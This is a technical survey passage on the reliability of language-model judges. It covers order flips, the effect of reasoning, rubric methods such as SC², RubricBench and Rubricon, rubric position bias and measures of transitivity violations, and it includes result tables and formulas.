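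M-Prometheus-7B, which has the same starting model but was trained on many example judgments, did better overall, at 0.528. JudgeLRM-7B was ahead only on mathematics, where it flipped on 40% of the pairs, compared with 49% for M-Prometheus-7B. Thinking also helped Qwen3-4B most on mathematics. The two judges differed in training data as well as training method, so the comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

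### Effects on order flips

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the two answers were swapped, its verdict stayed the same in 83.4% of cases without reasoning and 91.3% with it. Most of the improvement came from mathematics and code, where consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. On ordinary chat, consistency was 95.3% with or without reasoning. The log-odds model of order effects predicts this pattern if reasoning mainly makes the judge more certain which answer is right.

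Feng and colleagues asked all 13 judges in Sage for an explanation before the verdict in their main experiment, and for only the verdict in a second run. On the easy set, ten of the 13 flipped more often without the explanation. On the hard set, seven flipped more often without it and six flipped less often, but the flip rate changed by less than 0.02 for six of the 13. The table shows the other seven judges. Each cell gives the rate with an explanation, then the rate without.

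| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.162 → 0.180 | 0.413 → 0.649 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.133 → 0.191 | 0.415 → 0.550 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.279 → 0.296 | 0.464 → 0.559 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.221 → 0.364 | 0.573 → 0.625 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 → 0.141 | 0.460 → 0.417 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 → 0.152 | 0.502 → 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.157 → 0.129 | 0.467 → 0.349 |

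Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard pairs while the strongest can do without it. That fits some of the results, but GPT-4o-mini had the second-highest flip rate of all 13 judges on the hard set with explanations and improved a good deal without them. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, although the larger Qwen3-30B became much worse. Each of the seven judges moved in the same direction on both sets, so the effect seems to depend on the particular model more than on its general strength. (The run without explanations also accounts for the odd result in the debate experiment, where Qwen3-30B appeared to improve. Its baseline there, 0.649, is the same as its rate without an explanation.)

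An explanation could increase flips on close pairs just by adding randomness, since the judges ran at their default temperatures. Fewer flips could also result from more ties.

A model like Gemini-2.5-Pro reasons internally before it answers, so the instruction removes only the visible explanation. Its small change on the hard set, from 0.250 to 0.244, therefore doesn't show that it could judge equally well without reasoning. Feng and colleagues ran a better test by varying the amount of internal reasoning in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has low, medium and high settings. The judge became more consistent as the setting increased, though they describe the improvement as minor.

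Counting flips also hides a change in the size of the shifts caused by position bias. Wang and colleagues measured how far GPT-4o's probability for a text moved when the order changed, with a complete reversal counting as 1. On RewardBench answers, the average movement was 0.086 with an explanation and 0.087 without. The average squared movement, which gives large changes more weight, was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without, so more of the movement came from large shifts when the judge gave an explanation.

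The two averages can be nearly equal only if almost every movement is close to 0 or 1. With explanations, GPT-4o's verdict therefore reversed completely on about 8% of the pairs, and its probabilities hardly changed on the others. Without explanations, the total movement was the same but included many smaller shifts. If A's probability drops from 90% to 60% when it moves to second place, A still wins in both orders, and the average of 75% is informative. A drop from 100% to 0% gives an uninformative average of 50%.

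### Fewer order flips but more conflicts between pairs

Xu and colleagues found that reasoning can improve one kind of consistency while making another worse. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three closely matched models (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early GPT-4) to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval test set. The judge compared all three pairs of answers to each instruction and saw each pair in both orders.

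| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions where all three preferences survived a swap | 217 | 301 |
| Instructions with a transitivity violation, counting near-even averages as ties | 68 | 153 |
| Instructions with a cycle, not allowing ties | 23 | 47 |

Reasoning reduced position bias but roughly doubled the number of conflicts between pairs. Almost all of those conflicts involved at least one preference that reversed under the swap. Among the instructions where all three preferences were stable, only one violation occurred, with or without reasoning. The extra conflicts therefore don't show that reasoning made the judge's preferences stable but circular.

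Sharpening is a likely explanation. When a judge is certain in both orders but picks a different text in each, its average is close to 50%. Xu and colleagues count any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so complete reversals create ties, and a tie between A and C is a violation if A beats B and B beats C. If ties aren't allowed, a tiny difference decides the winner almost at random, and random winners sometimes form a cycle. A judge that doesn't reason first might give A 90% in one order and 40% in the other, which averages 65%, a clear preference for A. Xu and colleagues attribute violations to a combination of position bias and criteria that shift from one pair to the next, and explanations could make those shifts larger too.

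Wang and colleagues saw a change in the same direction on MT-Bench, but the increases were small. When the judge explained its choices, the share of triples that violated transitivity rose from 2.2% to 2.6% for GPT-4o and from 21.8% to 23.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures come from taking the most likely verdict in each order. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced Llama's rate to 4.0% with explanations and 2.3% without. Changing how the verdict is read therefore improved consistency much more here than removing the explanation did.

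### Answering the question first

A judge that reads an answer before working out its own may follow the answer's mistakes, as GPT-4 did with the price of ten books. Ordinary reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 11 models reasoned about whether individual answers were correct, on tasks that included mathematics, exam questions and writing. Every model marked too many answers correct, exceeding the true share by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

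Their remedy is to have the judge answer the question separately and then give it its own answer as a reference. This raised the correlation between judging ability and answering ability by an average of 0.35. An evaluator could then choose a judge partly by how well it answers similar questions, since test results for answering are often easier to find. However, a higher correlation does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a judge that gets the question wrong now has a wrong reference and may reject a correct answer as a result.

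A reference answer from a stronger model reduces that risk. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, one from Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on mathematics and code from 77.1% to 85.7% without thinking. References are less suitable for open-ended questions, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

### Using reasoning where it pays

Reasoning changes relatively few verdicts on easy material. On ordinary chat, Qwen3-4B was right both with and without thinking in 93.4% of cases. Thinking corrected the verdict in 2.7% of cases and introduced an error in 1.8%. On difficult chat, it corrected 22.5% and introduced errors in 4.0%. Jayarao and colleagues therefore suggest judging simple comparisons without thinking and harder ones with it.

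The quick verdict can help identify hard comparisons. If a judge without reasoning gives the same text a high probability in both orders, repeating the comparison with reasoning is unlikely to change much. If the orders conflict or the average is close to even, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with reasoning, preferably several times in each order so that the result doesn't depend on one explanation. This method will miss cases where the quick judge is confidently wrong, so questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, should be judged with reasoning from the start.

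## Breaking the comparison into aspects and criteria

When a judge explains its choice freely, the explanation can contradict itself. *Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a judge that first calls a property common to both texts and later counts it as a strength of only one. More structure may prevent this. The judge can fill in a table of the texts' similarities and differences, or it can check the texts against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

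### A strength that both texts share

Suppose a newspaper reports that a city will close a bridge in March for eight months of repairs. The work will cost $4 million, and buses will take another route. Two summaries cover the story.

Summary A: "Mill Street Bridge will close in March for eight months of repairs, and buses will take another route."

Summary B: "Mill Street Bridge will close in March for repairs costing $4 million. The work will take eight months."

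A judge writes that both summaries give the date and length of a bridge closure, then picks summary A because it includes the length. Summary B includes it too, so this is no reason to prefer A. A table of the details in each summary makes the mistake easy to see.

| Aspect | Only in A | Only in B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | | | Closes in March, for eight months |
| Effect on travel | Buses take another route | | Bridge closed |
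| Cost | | $4 million | |

If the judge's reasoning were entered in this table, "eight months" would appear under both "Only in A" and "In both", so one of the two entries would have to be wrong. Once that error is corrected, the choice depends on whether readers need the bus information more than the cost. The table can't settle that choice, but it does rule out an answer based on the wrong entry.

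### How SC² works

Yan and colleagues call their method SC², for structured comparative reasoning. Google's PaLM-2-L first reads 50 pairs of texts from a task, such as summarising news, and condenses what it finds into five aspects to use for every pair in that task. (Another version proposes new aspects for each pair.) PaLM-2-L then fills in a table like the one above, stating under each aspect what is unique to each text and what they share.

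The method looks for a table that the model is likely to write and that doesn't contradict itself. If $a$ stands for the aspects and $c_i$ for the row on aspect $i$, the target is

$$P(c \mid a) \propto \prod_i l(c_i)\, P(c_i \mid c_{<i}, a).$$

Here $P(c_i \mid c_{<i}, a)$ is the probability that the model writes row $i$ after the earlier rows, and $l(c_i)$ is higher the more consistent the row is. There are far too many possible tables to check, so SC² samples eight. Language models are also unreliable at rating consistency as a number, so SC² shows a model two tables at a time and asks which has less overlap between its similarities and its differences. Writing $l'(c, c') = 1$ if table $c$ is at least as consistent as $c'$, and 0 otherwise, the best of the sampled tables $C$ is the one that wins the most comparisons:

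$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \sum_{c' \neq c} l'(c, c').$$

Finding it exactly takes 56 calls, because there are 28 pairs of tables and the sum includes each pair in both orders. SC² instead uses a knockout, which reduces eight tables to four, then two, then one, in seven calls. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then reads the two texts with the winning table and gives a verdict. Including the eight calls that write the tables and the one for the verdict, a full run with fixed aspects takes 16 calls.

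The knockout gives the same winner as the exhaustive search only if the comparisons of tables are transitive, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't always. Noise can also eliminate the best table. If the model picks the more consistent of two tables 80% of the time, the best table wins all three rounds with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%, which is still much better than the 12.5% chance of drawing it at random. Position bias can decide a match too, because each match shows the two tables in only one order.

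In a test on 100 items, accuracy was 63% with a randomly chosen table, 71% with the knockout winner and 73% with the exhaustive search. The last two results differ by only two items, so the 49 extra calls improved accuracy very little.

### What SC² gained

The main experiment covered summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, chatbot answers that people had rated for helpfulness or harmlessness, and documents retrieved for search queries. In the table, self-consistency means the majority verdict of eight chain-of-thought runs. Each number is the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels.

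| Judge and method | Reddit | News summaries | Helpful | Harmless | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct prompt | 62.9 | 61.4 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 44.4 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 63.7 | 64.5 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 64.9 | 63.3 | 60.6 | 58.8 | 50.6 |
| GPT-3.5, SC² | 68.4 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4, direct prompt | 66.4 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 52.0 |
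| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 68.8 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4, self-consistency | 71.7 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4, SC² | 73.8 | 70.7 | 66.6 | 63.0 | 64.7 |

SC² beat self-consistency in all ten comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points with GPT-3.5 and 2.3 with GPT-4. Each dataset has only about 250 to 290 items, so each accuracy has a standard error of about three points, and the result on any one dataset is weak evidence. If one method was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the 1,305 items across all five datasets, the standard error of the overall difference would be about 1.2 points, which makes the average gain fairly convincing but not certain.

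The search results are the least informative. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-3.5 scored below that with a direct prompt or chain-of-thought. SC² raised its score to 53%, which is within the margin of error of guessing.

The comparison also favours SC² because SC² makes twice as many calls as self-consistency and uses a second model, PaLM-2-L, to help GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yan and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test on 100 items from one dataset, with GPT-4 doing every step and both methods using the same number of calls.

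| Total calls | SC² | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.2% | 70.0% |
| 15 | 73.8% | 72.0% |
| 24 | 75.0% | 72.0% |

They conclude that SC² is consistently more accurate for the same number of calls, but it was behind at eight calls. This may be because $n$ tables need $n$ calls to write, $n - 1$ to compare and one for the verdict, or $2n$ in total, so eight calls allow only four tables. With 100 items, a three-point lead at 24 calls could also be chance. The pattern was the same when worked examples were added to the prompts, with SC² slightly behind at eight calls and ahead by up to two points at 15 and 24.

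Much of the gain came from sampling several tables and selecting one. With a single sampled table, accuracy was about the same as for the other methods, and it stopped improving beyond eight tables. Listing the aspects in a direct prompt changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. Five fixed aspects per task worked at least as well as new aspects for every pair, and they require less computation.

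Selecting for consistency doesn't check a table against the texts. A table that lists the cost as mentioned only in A can be wrong without contradicting itself. A table with an empty "In both" column can't have any overlap, however much the texts share.

In a small study, three annotators chose between two texts on each of 194 questions, then saw a table from SC² and could change their answers. Tables that had won a knockout against other tables tended to move them from wrong answers to right ones, while unselected tables sometimes misled them. Some annotators said a table had helped them understand the texts, but others complained of invented facts, mostly in the unselected tables.

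SC² is now mainly of historical interest. It used models from 2023, and Yan and colleagues measured accuracy without reporting whether the tables made verdicts less likely to change when the order of the texts was swapped. More recent work uses rubrics instead of tables of differences.

### From aspects to rubrics

An aspect is a topic for the judge to consider, such as "timing" in the bridge summaries. A criterion is a specific requirement that a summary either meets or doesn't, such as stating when the bridge will close. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the criterion-based method as replacing one overall judgment with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and notes that benchmarks for following instructions, replicating research and answering medical questions have adopted it.

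The separate verdicts then need combining. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, score a text on a rubric of $m$ criteria by the share of the available weight that it earns:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_m v_m}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m},$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the text meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. They give critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. (Some rubrics also use negative weights to penalise faults, and the denominator then counts only the positive ones.)

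A rubric for the bridge story might treat the timing as critical, the effect on travel as major and the cost as minor. Both summaries meet the timing criterion. If only A meets the travel criterion and only B meets the cost criterion, A scores $8/9$, or 0.89, and B scores $6/9$, or 0.67. If the weights of travel and cost were swapped, B would win by the same margin. With a rubric, the evaluator still has to decide what readers need most, but does so openly and only once, before seeing the summaries.

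Checking each text against the rubric separately keeps the advantages of separate scoring. However, many systems show the judge both texts with the rubric and ask for a single verdict, so the order of the texts can still affect the verdict.

### One rubric for every pair

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges without a rubric change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next (situational preference). To test this, they had a judge write one rubric for each question in Sage and use it for all 15 pairs of answers. Order flips fell by 16.1%, and ranking violations (the number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking) fell by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that flipped on 40% of pairs would flip on about 34% with the rubric. They don't name the judge in their discussion of the test.

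Feng and colleagues conclude that shifting criteria cause much of the inconsistency. The fall in order flips is hard to explain this way, because both orders of a pair contain the same two answers, so criteria that depend only on the answers would stay the same after a swap. The rubric may instead have stopped the judge from choosing new criteria on every run.

The ranking violations provide little separate support. No ranking can be consistent with both verdicts of an order flip, so every flip adds at least one violation. In Sage's main experiment, order flips account for at least 89% of each judge's violations on the hard set.

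Suppose a judge has 100 violations, 90 of them from order flips. A 16.1% fall in flips would reduce the 90 to 75.5, and the total would drop by 14.5% if nothing else changed. A drop of only 11.0% means the other violations, which come from conflicts between pairs, rose from 10 to 13.5. Part of that rise may be a side effect of the measure. A pair that flips adds the same number of violations whichever way a ranking orders its two texts, so when it stops flipping, the measure can pick up a conflict with other pairs that it missed before. Even so, the result shows that the rubric made the judge more consistent on individual pairs, and gives little reason to think it made the judge's choices on different pairs agree with each other.

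A more direct test would compare using one fixed rubric for all pairs with using a new rubric for each pair. Both versions would make the judge work through criteria first, but only the fixed rubric would keep those criteria the same across pairs.

Fixed criteria also can't distinguish two answers when both meet all of them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) instead adapts the criteria to the differences between the two answers. To keep the criteria from drifting, it derives them from a fixed set of general principles called a meta-rubric. The judge compares the answers on one criterion at a time, and a separate step combines the results.

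### Rubrics that judges write for themselves

A judge can write a rubric with little computation. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses one such procedure as a baseline. The judge reads only the user's prompt, sketches what a strong answer needs, lists likely failures, and writes four to seven questions that it can check independently. It then uses those questions to compare the two answers.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how good such rubrics are. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets and kept the difficult ones, such as pairs in which the worse answer is better formatted, more confident or at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items for each prompt without seeing the answers. Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with its own rubric and with the experts' rubric.

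| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For most of the judges, writing their own rubric added less than five points, while the experts' rubric added at least 22 more. Scores without a rubric were low partly because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs with misleading answers and pairs on which model judges reasoned badly. These judges would therefore do better on ordinary pairs.

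One prompt in the benchmark asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric rewards an answer that asks for the missing rate. A model's rubric focused on the arithmetic instead, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total. Many users would want to be asked for the rate, but some might prefer an estimate with a clearly stated assumption. Part of the gap between the two rubrics may therefore be a difference in taste. An expert's rubric gives the judge information about what people similar to the benchmark's annotators value, which the judge can't always infer from the prompt.

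This is clearest for safety. Gemini-3-Flash judged 25% of the safety pairs correctly with rubrics it wrote itself and 91% with the experts' rubrics, which state when an answer should refuse. The rubric that helped Qwen3-4B judge safety also spelled out the policy.

The models' rubrics were long enough. One method, OpenRubric, produced an average of 15.4 items per rubric, while most of the experts' rubrics had four to six. Yet its items covered less than half of what the experts had listed, and 73% of them matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched items hallucinations, which seems too strong, since the experts listed only essentials and an extra item could still be reasonable. But extra items reduce the weight of the important ones if all items count equally.

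More computation didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, and further rounds of revision changed the accuracy of both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash by no more than about a percentage point.

### Building a rubric from sample answers

A model may write better criteria after seeing how real answers differ. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written with and without this information. It tested them on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on PPE, which has about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

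| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| From the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

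Rubrics written from the prompt alone made both of Shen and colleagues' judges worse by 10 to 16 points, but such rubrics helped a little on RubricBench. The difference may come from how the verdict was reached. On RubricBench, the judge always had to choose an answer. Shen and colleagues instead add up the criteria that each answer meets and prefer the answer with the higher total. If the criteria are so general that both answers meet them all, the result is a tie. Ties that count as errors can push accuracy below 50%, whereas random noise would only pull it towards 50%.

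Recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) starts with criteria that a model writes after reading the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "Explains the cause" might become separate questions about each step of the explanation. RRD then discards criteria that repeat others or that favour an answer from a weak model (Llama-3-8B) over one from a strong model (GPT-4o). It stops once it has rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, this process increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

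More criteria help only if they provide different information. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right),$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how well each criterion points to the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes the size of the criteria's errors and how far they occur together. If $m$ criteria are equally good and have equal weights, and every two have errors with the same correlation, the fraction is proportional to the equivalent number of independent votes in a panel of $m$ judges. With a correlation of 0.3, ten criteria are worth 2.7 independent ones and 20 are worth 3.0, so doubling the length of the rubric achieves almost nothing. RRD's last step adjusts the weights to stop groups of overlapping criteria from dominating the total.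 This added 2.5 points for GPT-4o on PPE, which is large enough to make that a reliable difference.

Some of the improvement on JudgeBench may simply be due to the sample answers, half of which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than either judge. On a mathematics problem, the rubric writer could take the correct result from those samples, and the rubric would then serve partly as a reference answer.

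*Rubricon*, published in October 2026, develops the same idea. It uses five sample answers from a strong model and three from a weak one. For each criterion, it calculates an edge, which is the strong model's pass rate minus the weak model's. If 80% of the strong answers and 30% of the weak ones pass, the edge is 0.5. The model drafts five rubrics, and the software keeps the one with the highest average edge.

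The next stage adds missing criteria. In one step, a model writes a deliberately bad answer that the current rubric might fail to penalise. A separate reviewer, also a language model, is given only the task and that answer, and lists the answer's faults. The model that wrote the answer then turns any new faults into criteria. The last stage removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

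Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers with the new rubrics and with experts' rubrics, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Agreement was 9% higher than with the best competing method. This result is consistent with RubricBench, where the rubrics came from the instruction alone and extra computation didn't help. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that models can't reliably assess their own rubrics and need outside evidence, such as how often real answers pass each criterion.

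That evidence is limited because a strong model's answers can differ from a weak model's in style as well as quality. If the strong model also writes longer answers, a criterion that rewards length will have a positive edge and be kept.

### When a judge has a good rubric and ignores it

Even with the experts' rubrics, the best judge on RubricBench was wrong on about 15% of pairs. Some of those pairs may have disputable labels, but Zhang and colleagues also found judges that interpreted a criterion correctly and then failed to apply it. When one rubric required complete replacement code, the judge wrote that answer B didn't provide it, then chose B for its better explanation. Jeong and colleagues found the same failure in judges without rubrics.

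In another case, both answers met every item on the rubric. The judge broke the tie by which answer fitted better with healthy drinking habits, a criterion that wasn't on the rubric. A fixed rubric can't prevent criteria from shifting when both answers satisfy it and the judge must still name a winner. Letting the judge report a tie in such cases would be more accurate.

Having software add up the verdicts prevents a judge from noting a failure and then overlooking it, but it doesn't guarantee that an essential requirement decides the outcome. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, an answer that fails one critical criterion can still beat one that fails two major criteria. If a requirement is absolute, the software should reject any answer that fails it before adding up the other verdicts.

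### The order of the rubric

Rubrics can bring back position bias in a new form. A judge that scores a text from 1 to 5 often sees a list describing each score, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats choosing from this list as a multiple-choice question. The study rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time.

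On news summaries from SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All six judges in the study were open models, so the results don't show how strongly the leading commercial models favor one position over another.

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, their order also affects the scores. Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one of SummEval's criteria differed by 0.80 points, on a five-point scale, between the best and worst positions in the list. The effect was statistically significant for 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Scoring one criterion per call avoids this problem but requires more calls.

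These effects can change which text wins. For prompts with four candidate answers, the study compared scores from a fixed list with averages over ten rotated lists. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Bias probably doesn't explain all of this, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias and its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. The judges ran at temperature zero, so a fixed list gives nearly the same whole-number score each time. Close answers can therefore tie, and averaging over ten lists can separate them.

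Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Showing it worked examples of the lowest and highest scores reduced the bias by about a third. Changing the number of options on the scale helped less predictably, but for five of the six judges the bias was weakest with three or five and stronger with two or nine.

Averaging over several orders is the more dependable remedy. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human ratings, and three orders gave 70% of that improvement, while five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Strongly biased judges improved the most, and some less biased judges did not measurably improve.

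### Choosing how much structure to add

The number of model calls a structured judgment needs depends on how much the evaluator can reuse across comparisons. Checking six answers against five criteria, one criterion per call, takes 30 calls, the same as comparing all 15 pairs in both orders. SC² would take 240 calls for those 15 pairs because it needs new tables for each pair.

For a short list of important questions, people can write the criteria themselves, and they need only a few. On RubricBench, Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two randomly chosen items from the experts' rubrics, compared with 58.0% when it wrote a whole rubric itself.

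## Checking whether a set of verdicts fits one ranking

A judge's verdicts on different pairs of texts may conflict even when a rubric gives it fixed criteria. To check for conflicts, an evaluator has the judge compare every pair among several texts and looks for a ranking that fits all the verdicts. This requires no answer key, and it can reveal conflicts that don't show up when the judge sees a single pair again. The results are hard to interpret, because a judge with one steady standard and some noise can also produce cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

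### Counting cycles

Three texts make three pairs, so without ties there are eight possible sets of verdicts. Six of these fit a ranking, one for each way to order three texts. The other two are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. A judge that flips a coin for each pair therefore produces a cycle 25% of the time. A reported cycle rate of 5% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would give only 25%.

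Six texts contain 20 triples and 50 texts contain 19,600, but nobody has to inspect them one by one. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula that needs only the number of wins, $s_i$, for each of the $n$ texts:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one text that beats the other two. A text with four wins beats both others in six triples, one for each pair of texts it beats. Suppose six texts have 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Then 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 16 of the 20 triples have no cycle, and the remaining four are cycles. Coin flips would produce five cycles on average, and often two more or two fewer, so this judge may have been guessing, but one question with six texts isn't enough to tell.

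Pokharel and colleagues convert the cycle count into a coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised for human judges. It equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. The maximum for six texts is eight, so the judge above scores 0.5. That is only modestly above the 0.375 that coin flips over six texts score on average. The coin-flip average approaches zero only with many texts, so the plain cycle rate is easier to interpret.

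An evaluator can also estimate the cycle rate from some of the pairs. If the judge compares a random half of the pairs among 50 texts, about an eighth of the triples, or 2,450, will have all three verdicts. The cycle rate among these triples is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all triples.

### The fewest verdicts to change

One wrong verdict can create several cycles or none. Suppose a judge ranks eight texts perfectly, except that it prefers the worst text to the best. That error creates six three-text cycles, one for each text in between. If the judge instead reverses two neighbouring texts, there are no cycles, because the verdicts fit a slightly different ranking. An alternative to counting cycles is to find the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking, which is one in the first example and zero in the second.

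Feng and colleagues use this measure in Sage and call it weak total order violation ("weak" because the ranking may include ties). For each question, they take the judge's 30 verdicts on six answers, two for each pair, and find the ranking $O$ that conflicts with the fewest:

$$\text{TOV}(Q) = \min_{O} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{1}\left[J(Q, A_i, A_j) \neq p_{ij}\right]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is 1 if the ranking puts $A_i$ above $A_j$, −1 if it puts $A_i$ below, and 0 if the two tie. Six answers have 4,683 possible rankings, including those with ties, so a computer can try them all.

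Every order flip requires changing at least one verdict. A cycle among three texts requires two changes even if the judge never flips, because the verdict on one pair has to change in both orders. The table separates the changes that order flips alone require (15 times the flip rate) from the rest.

| Judge | Easy set: changes per question | Hard set: changes per question | Hard set: required by order flips | Hard set: the rest |
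|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.09 | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 1.49 | 5.18 | 4.97 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.16 | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 4.43 | 7.69 | 6.96 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.49 | 7.76 | 6.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.41 | 8.87 | 8.60 | 0.27 |
| Graduate students | 2.24 | 6.52 | 4.98 | 1.54 |

For the model judges, conflicts between pairs add little information beyond the flip rate. The two measures also predict errors on questions with known answers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.88 for conflicts between pairs and 0.89 for the flip rate.

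We can't use the last column to rank the judges by how steady their standards are, because order flips can hide conflicts between pairs. GPT-5-Chat flipped on 44% of the hard pairs, which left fewer pairs that could show a conflict. The students' high figure on the hard set probably reflects differences between people, since different students judged the two orders.

The measure gives a slightly higher minimum error rate than the flip rate does. If correct verdicts fit a ranking, the number of wrong verdicts is at least the number that would have to change to make them all fit one. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the hard set, that minimum is 4.08 out of 30, or 13.6%, compared with 12.5% from order flips alone.

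### Ties and order flips

Xu and colleagues looked for conflicting verdicts within four groups of three models, chosen to have different gaps in strength. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, again averaging over both orders and counting near-even averages as ties. The table gives the share of instructions on which the three verdicts violated transitivity, then the share on which they formed a cycle when ties were not allowed.

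| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo: violations | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo: violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (wide gaps) | 4.0% | 0.3% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.3% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, early GPT-4 (all close) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

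GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity most often when all three models were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo had about the same high rate for every group, close to 25%. With ties allowed, a judge that chose among win, loss and tie at random would have a rate of 52%, because 14 of the 27 possible sets of three verdicts violate transitivity. The 25% rate expected from coin flips is a baseline only for the columns without ties, where both judges stayed below 3%.

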